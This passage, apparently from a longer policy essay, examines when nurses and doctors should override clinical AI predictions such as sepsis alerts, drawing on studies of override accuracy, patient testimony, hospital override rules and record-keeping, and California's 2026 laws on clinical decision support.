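Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians need not always choose between their own judgment and a program's recommendation. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The doctor prefers close monitoring, because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding after a bad experience with these drugs. The program's recommendation might prompt her to consider a short course instead. That may be sensible, but a compromise needs its own justification, because it can be worse than either option if it exposes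 the patient to bleeding without preventing another clot.

### Let the records decide

The remaining option is for clinicians to decide how much to defer based on how well the model has predicted outcomes for similar patients and how well their own overrides have turned out. Holm describes a Validation View, under which clinicians may use an opaque model if it has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and devices. Its defenders point out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. Meehl's record of advance predictions would provide similar evidence about the clinician.

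This approach removes much of the conflict between using all the evidence and deferring to the model. A clinician's total evidence includes what she knows about her own reliability. If her hunches have usually been wrong, she has good reason to give the next one little weight.

Suppose the nurse has recorded her concern about 50 earlier patients whom the model rated at about 4%, and eight of them had sepsis. That 16% rate supports treating the woman. But with only 50 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 29%, so even this record doesn't show conclusively that her risk is above the threshold.

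Most nurses have no such record, which is the main weakness of the approach, and seniority is a poor substitute. Results from other nurses can help a little. At the Mayo Clinic, strong worry had a likelihood ratio of about 18 for transfer to intensive care, which is not the same outcome as sepsis. Nobody has measured the ratio for sepsis among patients with the same model inputs, but if it were only 3, strong worry would still raise a 4% risk to 11%.

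When the records are missing, the team can still choose an action that needs less evidence to justify it. Repeating the woman's observations does almost no harm, so it might be worthwhile even at a risk of 1%. The model's estimate of 4% would then justify repeating them, and the nurse would not need to override the model.

### Is the estimate wrong, or is the model unreliable here?

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of evidence against an estimate, rebutting and undercutting. Rebutting evidence suggests that the estimate is wrong in a particular direction. If the woman's look is a sign of sepsis, her risk is higher than 4%. Undercutting evidence suggests that the model is a poor guide in this case. The team may learn, for example, that nobody has tested it on patients who have just had bowel surgery. That is a reason to doubt the 4%, but not a reason to think her risk is higher.

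A clinician is not necessarily justified in overriding a model just because it is untested on patients like hers. Bishop and Trout make this point with the VRAG, a formula for predicting violent reoffending. Its developers worked mainly with violent psychiatric patients in Canada, and as far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tested it on offenders in India. They argue that the question is whether the formula would do better than unaided judgement in India, not whether it would do as well there as in Canada. People tend to assume their own judgement will adapt to a new setting, but seldom have evidence that it will.

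The argument is weaker when the setting is new only to the model. The nurse may have cared for hundreds of patients after bowel surgery, and if she learned how they fared, she has an advantage over a model trained on other wards. If she has just arrived from a children's hospital, the model's lack of testing on her new ward gives her no reason to prefer her own view.

Sometimes the same problem makes an estimate less reliable and helps show whether it is too high or too low. If a laboratory result failed to reach the system, the estimate is less reliable. If the team also knows that the software fills the gap with a normal value and that the patient's actual result was abnormal, the estimate is probably too low.

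The views differ most when the model has a good track record and the nurse has none. This table covers a case in which the nurse puts the woman's risk at 20% after considering everything she knows.

| Situation | Use all the evidence | Defer to the better predictor | Give equal weight | Follow the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model well tested on such patients, nurse has no record | Treat, if 20% is her honest best estimate | Do not treat | Treat, at 12% | Check again before treating |
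| Model well tested, but 16% of similar patients who worried her had sepsis | Treat | Treat, since her judgement adds something | Treat | Treat, with some doubt |
| Model untested on such patients, nurse has no record | Treat, if 20% is still her best estimate | Follow whichever has done better in similar settings | No answer, since nobody knows whether they are equals | Look for more evidence |

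The first column depends on the nurse's estimate being reasonable, which someone who favours deference doubts. In the first row, following the records seems best, as long as the checks are quick. Untreated sepsis can become dangerous within hours, so if the checks would take that long, the team has to decide with the evidence it has.

### Does the nurse have to say why?

The nurse cannot explain what she has noticed, but nobody can say exactly why a complex model returned 4% either. If a good record justifies relying on the model without an explanation, it should also justify relying on the nurse. Pozzi and colleagues make the related point that when a doctor and a program disagree, people have no basis for demanding reasons only from the doctor unless they already know which is right.

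Bishop and Trout go further and criticise philosophers who tie justification to the ability to give reasons. They argue that feeling that you understand something is a poor sign that you do. Experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman in the 1960s support this. Psychologists at the time diagnosed patients partly from their drawings of people, and thought, for example, that paranoid patients drew large eyes. Research had already shown that these links did not exist. The Chapmans took 45 drawings by hospital patients, paired them with diagnoses at random and showed them to students. The students reported almost the same links as the clinicians. They still saw these links when the Chapmans arranged the pairs so that the opposite was true.

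A hospital that insists on a reason may therefore get a plausible one that is false. The nurse might report grey skin because ill patients are supposed to have it. It would be more useful for her to say that the woman looks ill, that she can't explain why, and that she first noticed it an hour ago.

A stated reason is still valuable because colleagues can check it. If the nurse says that the woman is breathing fast, a colleague can count her breaths and check whether the model already used her breathing rate. When the nurse can't explain her impression, nobody can tell how much of it comes from facts the model has already used. She therefore needs either a better track record than a nurse who can give a reason, or to ask for a less drastic action. An impression that would not justify a week of antibiotics can justify calling a doctor to the bedside.

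### A justification the patient can assess

The patient also needs to know why her team is overriding the model or following it. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) distinguish three kinds of justification: having good evidence for a belief, making a decision that fits the patient's values, and showing the patient how the decision fits them. They argue that patients are owed all three.

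Their main example is a doctor, Bob, who follows a program against his own judgement. His patient, Alice, has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. Bob would choose chemotherapy. The program recommends palliative care because it is designed to maximise a combined measure of the length and quality of life. On average, it gets better results than doctors do. Bob can't tell Alice whether the program predicts that chemotherapy would fail, or that it would work but cause her great discomfort. The difference matters a great deal to her because she might accept the discomfort to see the birth.

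An override also isn't justified just because the doctor is right and the patient has good reason to trust him. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for 30 years, chooses the treatment that suits her best and tells her only that she should trust him. He has still made a decision that was hers to make.

Holm thinks shared decisions often require an explanation of the program's output. If a program recommends removing both of a woman's breasts, she will want to know why it ranks this above the alternatives. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that knowing how a program works is usually the wrong kind of information, because it doesn't show the patient how the treatment fits her priorities. They seem right about most overrides. The woman on the ward needs to know that the sepsis model rates her risk as low, not how it weighs her pulse. She also needs to know that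 an experienced nurse is worried anyway, what harm antibiotics could do, and whether waiting for another blood test would be safe.

This is harder when the nurse can't explain an impression. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues that expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but that the advice is legitimate only if the patient can question the reasoning behind it. The woman can't question a feeling, but she can ask how often that feeling has been right. If it has been right one time in six, she can decide whether that risk justifies a course of antibiotics. If nobody knows, the team should tell her so. In an emergency, they may have to act first and explain afterwards.

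Patients can also help interpret an estimate. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) argues that doctors should treat patients as "fellow workers" in making sense of a program's output, not just as people with preferences. The woman might mention that she takes an unrecorded beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Her normal pulse would then be much less reassuring than the model's estimate implies.

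### Fair weight for what patients report

The woman has said she doesn't feel right, and staff could easily dismiss this because her score is low. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice for "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". One form is giving a person's word too little credit because of prejudice. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue that this happens to ill people, whom others may stereotype as confused, anxious or overwhelmed by their illness.

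In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) extend the argument to software. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people involved. When neither patients nor clinicians can get what they know into the system, they may be wronged and care may suffer. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that inviting patients to take part achieves little if nobody takes what they say seriously.

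A much-discussed example is NarxCare, an American program that helps clinicians judge a patient's risk from opioid painkillers. A patient in severe pain may get a high score, and a doctor may then doubt what she says about the pain. In 2021 Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared one of the program's measures with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. Patients the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and more severe pain. In 2024 other researchers still thought there was too little evidence to support using NarxCare widely.

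Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, accepts that NarxCare treats patients unjustly but thinks critics of medical AI often allege epistemic injustice too quickly. On Fricker's account, critics have to show that a patient was disbelieved because of prejudice. A doctor who trusts a score too much because of automation bias is mistaken but not necessarily prejudiced. It can also be reasonable to discount a patient's testimony if a well-tested model is more accurate on the question. Hummel allows that other benefits could sometimes outweigh an epistemic injustice. Writing about psychiatry in 2023, Brent Kious and colleagues were harsher, calling most such concerns unfounded and warning that too much emphasis on them could harm patients.

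Hummel borrows an example from the philosopher Morten Byskov to show that having a stake in a decision doesn't give someone relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care about landing safely, but few of them know how to fly the plane. Likewise, the woman is probably no better than the model at estimating her risk of sepsis. But she knows better than anyone whether she feels worse than she did yesterday, and the model may have no input for that. The model's general accuracy is no reason to disbelieve her about how she feels.

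Asking for proof that a symptom matters can be unfair. Hummel gives the example of fibromyalgia, in which pain persists although standard tests find nothing. If doctors accept only what those tests can show, patients have no way to provide that proof. The woman's complaint therefore deserves investigation even though her chart looks normal, but it doesn't by itself justify antibiotics.

Some staff may suspect that anxious patients exaggerate. Schurz discusses a similar problem in hiring. Men are stronger than women on average, but once an employer has tested an applicant's strength, the applicant's sex gives no further information about whether they can do heavy work. Similarly, a doctor who examines the woman's abdomen has less need to guess whether she tends to complain. Hummel suggests that accurate software could also make doubted patients more credible, as the knee X-ray program that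 Pierson and colleagues trained might do for people in pain.

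## What rules, records and training could a hospital adopt?

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who criticised the BioButton, had an earlier dispute with the hospital over sepsis alerts. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises her account, which the Wall Street Journal published in June 2023. An alert flagged a patient on her cancer ward as having sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm had not allowed for his leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative for sepsis.

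The hospital, by contrast, said that it recommends a blood draw after an alert but does not require one, and that it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only if they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use her judgement and contact the physician. Both the hospital and Beebe expected her to call a physician, but she thought she needed permission to skip the blood draw. The hospital could have prevented the confusion with a short written policy on who may decline the draw, whom they must tell and what happens if they are wrong.

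The negative test does not show that Beebe should have overridden the alert. Leukaemia can disturb the blood counts that a sepsis model may use, but it also makes serious infection more likely, and a blood draw can be worthwhile even if most results are negative. Beebe's stronger complaint was that she had no way of knowing why the alert had appeared. Because she could not tell whether the model had already used the leukaemia diagnosis, she did not know if her objection added any information.

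In a 2023 survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The last three percentages describe only about 250 people, all of whom already had a complaint about the software.

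National Nurses United received more than 2,300 responses to a survey in early 2024. Among nurses whose employers used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. The figure was 29% for software that assesses pain or wounds from images and sound. The respondents were union members and made up about 1% of the nearly 225,000 nurses the union represented (Castillo, 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). The union did not report a response rate or how it chose respondents, and it used the results to call for a pause on AI in health care.

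A nurse who cannot change a score may still be free to act against it. Hospitals have a good reason to lock the score, because if staff overwrite it, the hospital can no longer compare the model's estimates with theirs. In *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason cite the 2024 survey and say that most nurses "can't override the algorithm", but the union's figures do not support this.

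### Choosing a rule

Hospitals could regulate overrides in several ways.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | Any fact a clinician notices | Overrides due to fatigue or overconfidence | Harm from poor overrides |
| A stated reason | Careless overrides | Reasons that sound good but are false | Charting time, and some correct hunches |
| A second clinician's agreement | Mistakes that a fresh look reveals | Mistakes both clinicians make | Delay and a colleague's time |
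| A capped number | Overrides with little to gain | Confident mistakes | Good overrides after the cap |
| Discretion only in groups where clinicians add information | Overrides where clinicians have added little | Rare facts in the other groups | Thousands of past cases to find the groups |
| Overrides only towards more care | Illness the model missed | Unnecessary or harmful treatment | More tests, beds and side effects |
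| A second model that hides doubtful estimates | Estimates likely to be wrong | Facts that neither model has | Loss of some good estimates |

If a hospital asks clinicians why they overrode the model, a short list of reasons to choose from would work better than a blank text box. The list could include a fact missing from the model, harm from the treatment, the patient's wishes, doubts about the model for this type of patient, and an impression the clinician can't explain.

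The value of a second clinician's review depends on whether they form an independent view. Suppose clinicians want to override 100 yes-or-no predictions and are right about 60 of them. A colleague who examines each patient agrees with 48 of the 60 good overrides and 16 of the 40 bad ones. If only those overrides go ahead, there are 32 more correct decisions than with the model alone, compared with 20 more if every override goes ahead. If the colleague instead approves 80% of requests regardless of merit, 48 good and 32 bad overrides go ahead, and the gain falls to 16.

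The senior colleague should see the patient before seeing the score, because a doctor who hears the score first may repeat its mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had staged the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the effect in practice could be quite different.

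Second opinions also take time. Elven Mitchell, the intensive care nurse in Modesto, told National Nurses United's magazine (2024) that following up false alerts could take him close to an hour, because he had to call the attending physician and both of them had to write a report.

A cap on overrides makes most sense when each override uses a scarce resource, such as an intensive care bed. In Pokharel and colleagues' mathematical model, a worker with a limited number of overrides should use one only if it would do more good than she could expect from saving it for later. How quickly she should use them depends on whether the gains are similar from case to case or concentrated in a few.

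Suppose a nurse may override once in two days, and the possible gain averages 3 units a day. She should override on the first day only if the gain exceeds the 3 units she can expect from waiting. If each day brings a 25% chance of gaining 5 units, a 25% chance of gaining 7 and otherwise nothing, she should take either gain, so she will use her override on the first day half the time. If each day instead brings a 45% chance of gaining 2 units and a 5% chance of gaining 42, she should use it on the first day only for the 42. Pokharel and colleagues expect this kind of waiting to be useful in intensive care triage, because a rare override there can prevent a disaster.

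But the worker in their model knows exactly how much good each override would do. A cap can't make an overconfident clinician more accurate, and a clinician who has used up her allowance would have to follow an alert she knows is wrong. The St. Louis records can't show whether a cap works, because they date from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers had no scoring tool.

A hospital could target discretion better by allowing it only in some patient groups. Alur and colleagues found such a group among patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, but leaving only that group to the doctors meant sending home more people who needed care. The rule would also prevent doctors from acting on a decisive fact missing from the model when the patient is in any other group, so it needs an exception for plain facts that a colleague can check. The hospital would have to repeat the analysis that identifies the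 groups whenever it changed the model.

### One-way overrides and hidden estimates

A hospital might let clinicians override a model only to give more care, because a missed case of sepsis is usually worse than an unnecessary test, and reassuring signs are harder to establish than worrying ones. But this rule would stop clinicians from acting on some useful information. In the earlier example of 100 patients, it would lose the 10 units of net benefit that the doctor added by identifying people who could go home. It can also be unclear which option counts as more care. For example, Adam Hart refused to give fluids because he was trying to protect his patient's lungs.

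Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated something close to a one-way rule, in which doctors changed their assessment only if the model rated the patient as worse off than they had. When it did, the simulated doctors always changed their assessment for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and did so 20% of the time for everyone else. The study used emergency department records from Nashville and Boston to test two tasks: predicting at triage who would die or need intensive care within a day, and predicting at discharge who would return within 30 days.

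The researchers also trained "auditor" models to find predictions that were likely to be wrong or very uncertain, and hid those predictions from the simulated doctors. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with a range across the three kinds of auditor.

| Task | Doctors alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
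| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage the model was better than the doctors, so accepting its more serious ratings helped, and hiding some of them lost part of the benefit. At discharge the doctors were better, and accepting the model's warnings made their decisions much worse. Hiding doubtful predictions prevented most of that damage, but turning the model off would have worked about as well in Nashville and better in Boston. An auditor therefore seems most useful when a hospital doesn't know whether its clinicians or its model are better, or when that varies between patients.

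About half of the patients counted as returning within 30 days, an unusually high share, so the discharge results may partly reflect how the researchers defined the outcome. No real doctors took part, and real staff might misread a missing prediction. Brown and colleagues warn that people may start ignoring a prediction that appears only some of the time, or trust it too much when it does appear. A nurse might also take a blank screen to mean low risk, so it would be safer for the screen to display "no reliable estimate".

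A hospital could let anyone add a simple check, such as repeating a patient's observations or calling a doctor to the bedside. It could require a specific reason and a colleague's independent review before anyone withholds a recommended treatment, unless waiting would be dangerous. Staff also need to know that they will not lose their jobs over an honest mistake. Clinicians told the Journal that people whom managers punish for overriding will rely on the algorithm more. National Nurses United wants nurses to have a right to override, without threat of discipline, when doing so is "clinically appropriate", but someone would still have to decide what was appropriate.

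### What to record

To learn whether its rules work, a hospital needs to record each override so that someone can check it later, as Meehl proposed. The record for the hypothetical woman who had bowel surgery two days ago might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate and time | 4% risk of sepsis, 2:10 pm |
| Unseen information | Looks ill since about 1 pm, nurse can't say why; patient says she doesn't feel right |
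| Nurse's own probability | 20%, written before she saw the score |
| What she rejects | The estimate, not the 10% threshold |
| Action | Observations repeated, doctor called, antibiotics not yet started |
| Outcome to check | Sepsis within 48 hours, judged by a reviewer who sees neither probability |
| Result | Left blank until the review |

The nurse should write down her own estimate of the patient's risk before anyone knows the outcome, and ideally before she sees the model's score. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. Reviewers can then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI result, and how often they did the reverse. Nobody has time to do this for every patient, but a ward could do it for a random sample. The sample should include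 cases where the nurse agreed with the model, because she may have needed to override it in some of them.

Reviewers should look for evidence of infection at the time of the override, as well as for later collapse, because early treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

The record also has to distinguish disagreement from other reasons for declining advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a nurse practitioner two years out of training who declines to start a recommended SGLT2 inhibitor because she has never started one on her own. If 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians declined for that reason, software that counted every override as a vote against the drug would stop recommending it, even though it was suitable. Another clinician in the example accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, so her agreement is weak evidence that they are good.

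One health system has kept a simpler record, in which doctors could mark whether they agreed with a model's alerts. The alerts identified hospital patients at high risk of dying and prompted doctors to talk with them about the goals of their care. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,830 responses from December 2020 to December 2024, of which 15.7% were disagreements.

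One study compared two ways of narrowing down the patients flagged at a risk of 25% or more. The first kept only those for whom the doctor agreed with the alert, and the second kept only those with a risk of at least 50%. Both predicted death within 30 days poorly, with AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.57. The doctors' agreement caught more of the patients who died but raised more false alarms. The AUCs were low partly because every patient already had a high score, which left less difference between them to detect. Doctors disagreed with the alert more often for younger and less severely ill patients, but a mortality model would normally include age and severity.

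### How many overrides are enough?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a clinician's overrides are right 60% of the time or only half the time. If it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number of overrides it needs is about

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

Doctors in the mortality programme disagreed with about 287 alerts in four years. At that rate, the whole health system would take about 2.7 years to collect 194 disagreements. If 40 doctors had shared the alerts equally, each would have needed more than a century to reach that number. Comparing two clinicians requires even more, about 390 overrides from each.

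Judging individual clinicians on a small number of overrides mostly rewards luck. If 50 nurses each override 20 predictions and all of them are guessing with even odds, about three will be right at least 14 times. A hospital that promoted those three and retrained the three who were right least often would be reacting to chance.

Pooling results for a whole team, or for one kind of reason such as "patient looks ill", makes more sense, but it can hide real differences, like those between the good and poor bail judges. A compromise is to start from the team's record and move gradually towards each individual's as their overrides accumulate. Suppose the team has been right in 55% of its overrides. The hospital could treat a nurse who was right in 14 of 20 as if she had also made 100 typical overrides, which gives an estimated success rate of (55 + 14) / 120, or 57.5%. The choice of 100 depends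 on how much nurses really differ, and the hospital can revise it as the records grow.

Very good judgement takes much less time to detect, because about 20 overrides are enough to tell an 80% success rate from 50%. A ward could therefore soon learn whether to give clinicians more freedom to override the model based on plain, checkable facts, even if it takes years to learn the same about hunches.

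Overrides should be judged against a benchmark of being right half the time only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the threshold for giving antibiotics is a 10% risk of sepsis, the benchmark is a 10% rate of sepsis among overridden cases, and the hospital would need about 220 overrides to distinguish a true rate of 16% from 10%. The hospital should set the benchmark for each action before looking at the results.

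### Training people to disagree well

A model can be more accurate than a doctor only if it sometimes contradicts her. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this creates a central problem, because doctors don't know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it could lead them to the right answer. They conclude that algorithms must not only be accurate but also change doctors' minds when the doctors are wrong. They suggest structured interaction protocols, which set out how the doctor and the algorithm work together. This is promising, but at the bedside nobody yet knows whether the doctor or the model is wrong, so a protocol designed only to persuade would also persuade a nurse who has noticed something missing from the model's data.

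Medical education has offered little practical help. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles found in searches up to September 2023. It found a call to train physicians to manage disagreements with an algorithm, but only minimal and ambiguous descriptions of the skills they would need. Many articles assumed that AI would free up doctors' time, although checking its output may take extra time. A 2026 survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, found that 60% of nurses with access to AI tools at work said their employer had not trained them adequately.

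*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) gives teachers a more concrete procedure. In one invented case, a student examines a 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain that gets worse when he presses on her chest. Her ECG is normal and he wants to send her home, but the program rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission. The supervisor first asks the student to explain his reasoning and say where the program differs. She then asks which inputs the program uses, what it might be missing, what would change his mind, and what would happen if he or the program were wrong. Finally, she asks how he would document the decision and explain it to the patient. The questions are sensible and take only a few minutes, but Heslin leaves testing them to future work.

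A 2026 review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends that clinicians assess the patient before looking at the AI's advice and pause when it conflicts with what they find. It also recommends simulations in which the advice is deliberately wrong. These simulations should also include plenty of correct advice. If every surprising estimate is wrong, staff will learn to reject them, and participants in the eardrum experiment already did that too often.

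There is little evidence that training works. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which lessons in AI literacy did not eliminate automation bias among people using a language model for diagnosis. It also cites experiments by Cabitza and colleagues in which people who received a second opinion from a program erred more often by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. A course that only warns about automation bias could lead clinicians to ignore good advice even more often.

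Feedback may help more, because it tells clinicians which of their disagreements with the model were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's performance. It lists performance feedback among the influences, along with explanations and confidence signals, so the effect of feedback alone is unclear. A hospital could run its own trial cheaply by giving half its wards a monthly summary of how their overrides turned out, then comparing the accuracy of later overrides between the two groups of wards.

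Clinicians also need practice without the model. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. A nurse who always reads the score first might similarly lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Writing down her own estimate before seeing the score, for a sample of patients, would preserve that skill and supply data for the record.

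### What staff need to know about the inputs

Beebe could have judged her objection better if the alert had listed the diagnoses the model used. For a model with hundreds of inputs, a complete list would be too long to read at the bedside. The alert could more usefully list common bedside facts the model lacks, such as skin colour, confusion recorded only in a typed comment, or urine that nobody has charted yet.

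Staff also need to know what went into a patient's estimate and what it predicts. A nurse should be able to see, for example, that the latest pulse reading used is four hours old, or that the program filled in a missing laboratory result with a normal value. She should know whether ordering a lactate test raises the score, so that she doesn't count her own suspicion twice. She should also know which outcome the model predicts, over what period, and whether the estimate assumes the usual treatment.

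The quality of a model's input can depend on who collects it. In an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. An operator who gets a strange result may therefore need to repeat the scan before deciding whether to override the program.

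The order in which clinicians see a model's prediction and information about its quality may matter. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), clinicians chose treatments using trial results and a model's predictions. They followed the predictions before looking at information about the model's quality, and most could not explain the quality checks they had just used. The paper suggests requiring clinicians to review that information before they see the prediction. This might work during training or when a ward adopts a new model, but a nurse who had to do it for every alert would soon click through without reading.

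Knowing which facts a model lacks may still not improve decisions. In a 2022 online experiment, *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, researchers told people about relevant facts that were unavailable to a model. This changed how people combined those facts with the model's output but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, and the effect varied with their expertise. People probably still didn't know how much each missing fact mattered. A hospital with enough records could show this on the screen too. Next to the 4% estimate, the nurse might read that 16% of earlier patients with similar scores who looked ill to a nurse turned out to have sepsis.

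## What does the law allow, require and punish?

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that preserves clinicians' ability to use their own judgement when software informs a patient's care. The same day, he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from punishing clinicians just for overriding the software (Azra Bihorac, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

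### Permission to use judgement

AB 1979, the bill Newsom signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the text. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The bill defines such a system as any AI whose prediction, recommendation or similar output helps clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A trained sepsis model clearly qualifies. A fixed checklist such as the Glasgow-Blatchford Score may not, because California defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate an output.

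The law also bars hospitals from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence, so a program can't order fluids by itself. But in Adam Hart's case, a licensed charge nurse told him to start the fluids because of an alert. A California hospital could probably still use a protocol like that, as long as a nurse in Hart's position was free to use his judgement.

The April draft of the bill went further. It required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a professional used independent judgement when approving a decision based on it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July the bill required only reasonable steps to preserve professionals' ability to use their judgement, and the Board took a neutral position. The April duty would have been hard to enforce, because the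 record usually looks the same whether a clinician agreed with a model or just obeyed it. The final version is easier to satisfy, but it allows a clinician to follow every alert without thinking. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises the law as requiring clinicians to exercise their judgement, which is closer to the April draft than to the text Newsom signed.

California's medical association opposed AB 1979, and the state's hospital association opposed it unless amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979*. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who violate the law, and that licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The law doesn't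 define "reasonable steps", and it has no procedure for a nurse to complain that her hospital punished her for an override. A written policy like the one that could have prevented the dispute at UC Davis would probably count as a reasonable step.

Newsom signed two other bills that affect overrides. One, SB 503, deals with bias and takes effect on the same day as AB 1979. Holland & Knight report that developers and users of decision-support systems must make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could worsen access, care or outcomes for patients because of traits such as race, sex or age, and then take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Developers must also provide documents on a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance. A hospital should now be checking, for example, whether its sepsis model detects few cases among Black children. But the documents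 go to whoever deploys the system, so a bedside nurse may learn of a weakness only if the hospital tells her.

The other bill, SB 947, applies to employers in general from July 2027. Managers may not discipline or fire someone based on software output alone, and must corroborate it with other evidence. If a program ranked nurses by how often they dismissed alerts, a manager could not fire a nurse based only on that ranking. A manager who had also read the charts could still discipline a nurse for an override.

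Other states also protect judgement in general terms, as California does. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* notes that these states make clear that providers keep their independent professional judgement when they use AI.

### The protection that Newsom vetoed

AB 2575 would have forbidden employers to retaliate against workers "based solely on" their overriding or relying on a decision-support system. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who authored the bill, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that healthcare workers face a "double bind" because they are blamed if they follow a machine that is wrong and risk retaliation if they override it. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026) says that staffing and productivity systems can pressure nurses to comply even when nobody orders them to. Carmen Comsti, the union's head of government relations, argued that a nurse's job already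 includes a duty to alert doctors to anything that would not benefit the patient.

In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the state union's president, Sandy Reding, says that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach the bedside. They surely catch some, but the studies of overrides show that people also reject correct advice, and a law has to deal with both kinds of override.

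The opponents concentrated on the second kind of mistake. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review. They said it would also expose a hospital to liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review, in which colleagues assess a clinician's work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) lists the California Medical Association among the opponents, so the dispute was not simply between clinicians and managers.

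The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), addresses much of that objection. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to defer to a system or refrain from overriding it. A hospital could probably still have required a nurse to call a physician after an override. It could not have been sure whether it could require the physician's agreement beforehand, because that looks more like a ban on overriding.

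The California Hospital Association objects in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have barred action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed", but harm alone doesn't show that an override was careless. The bill would still have let a hospital act on evidence that a nurse had failed to examine the patient or had ignored an obvious symptom, because the override would then not have been the only reason for the action.

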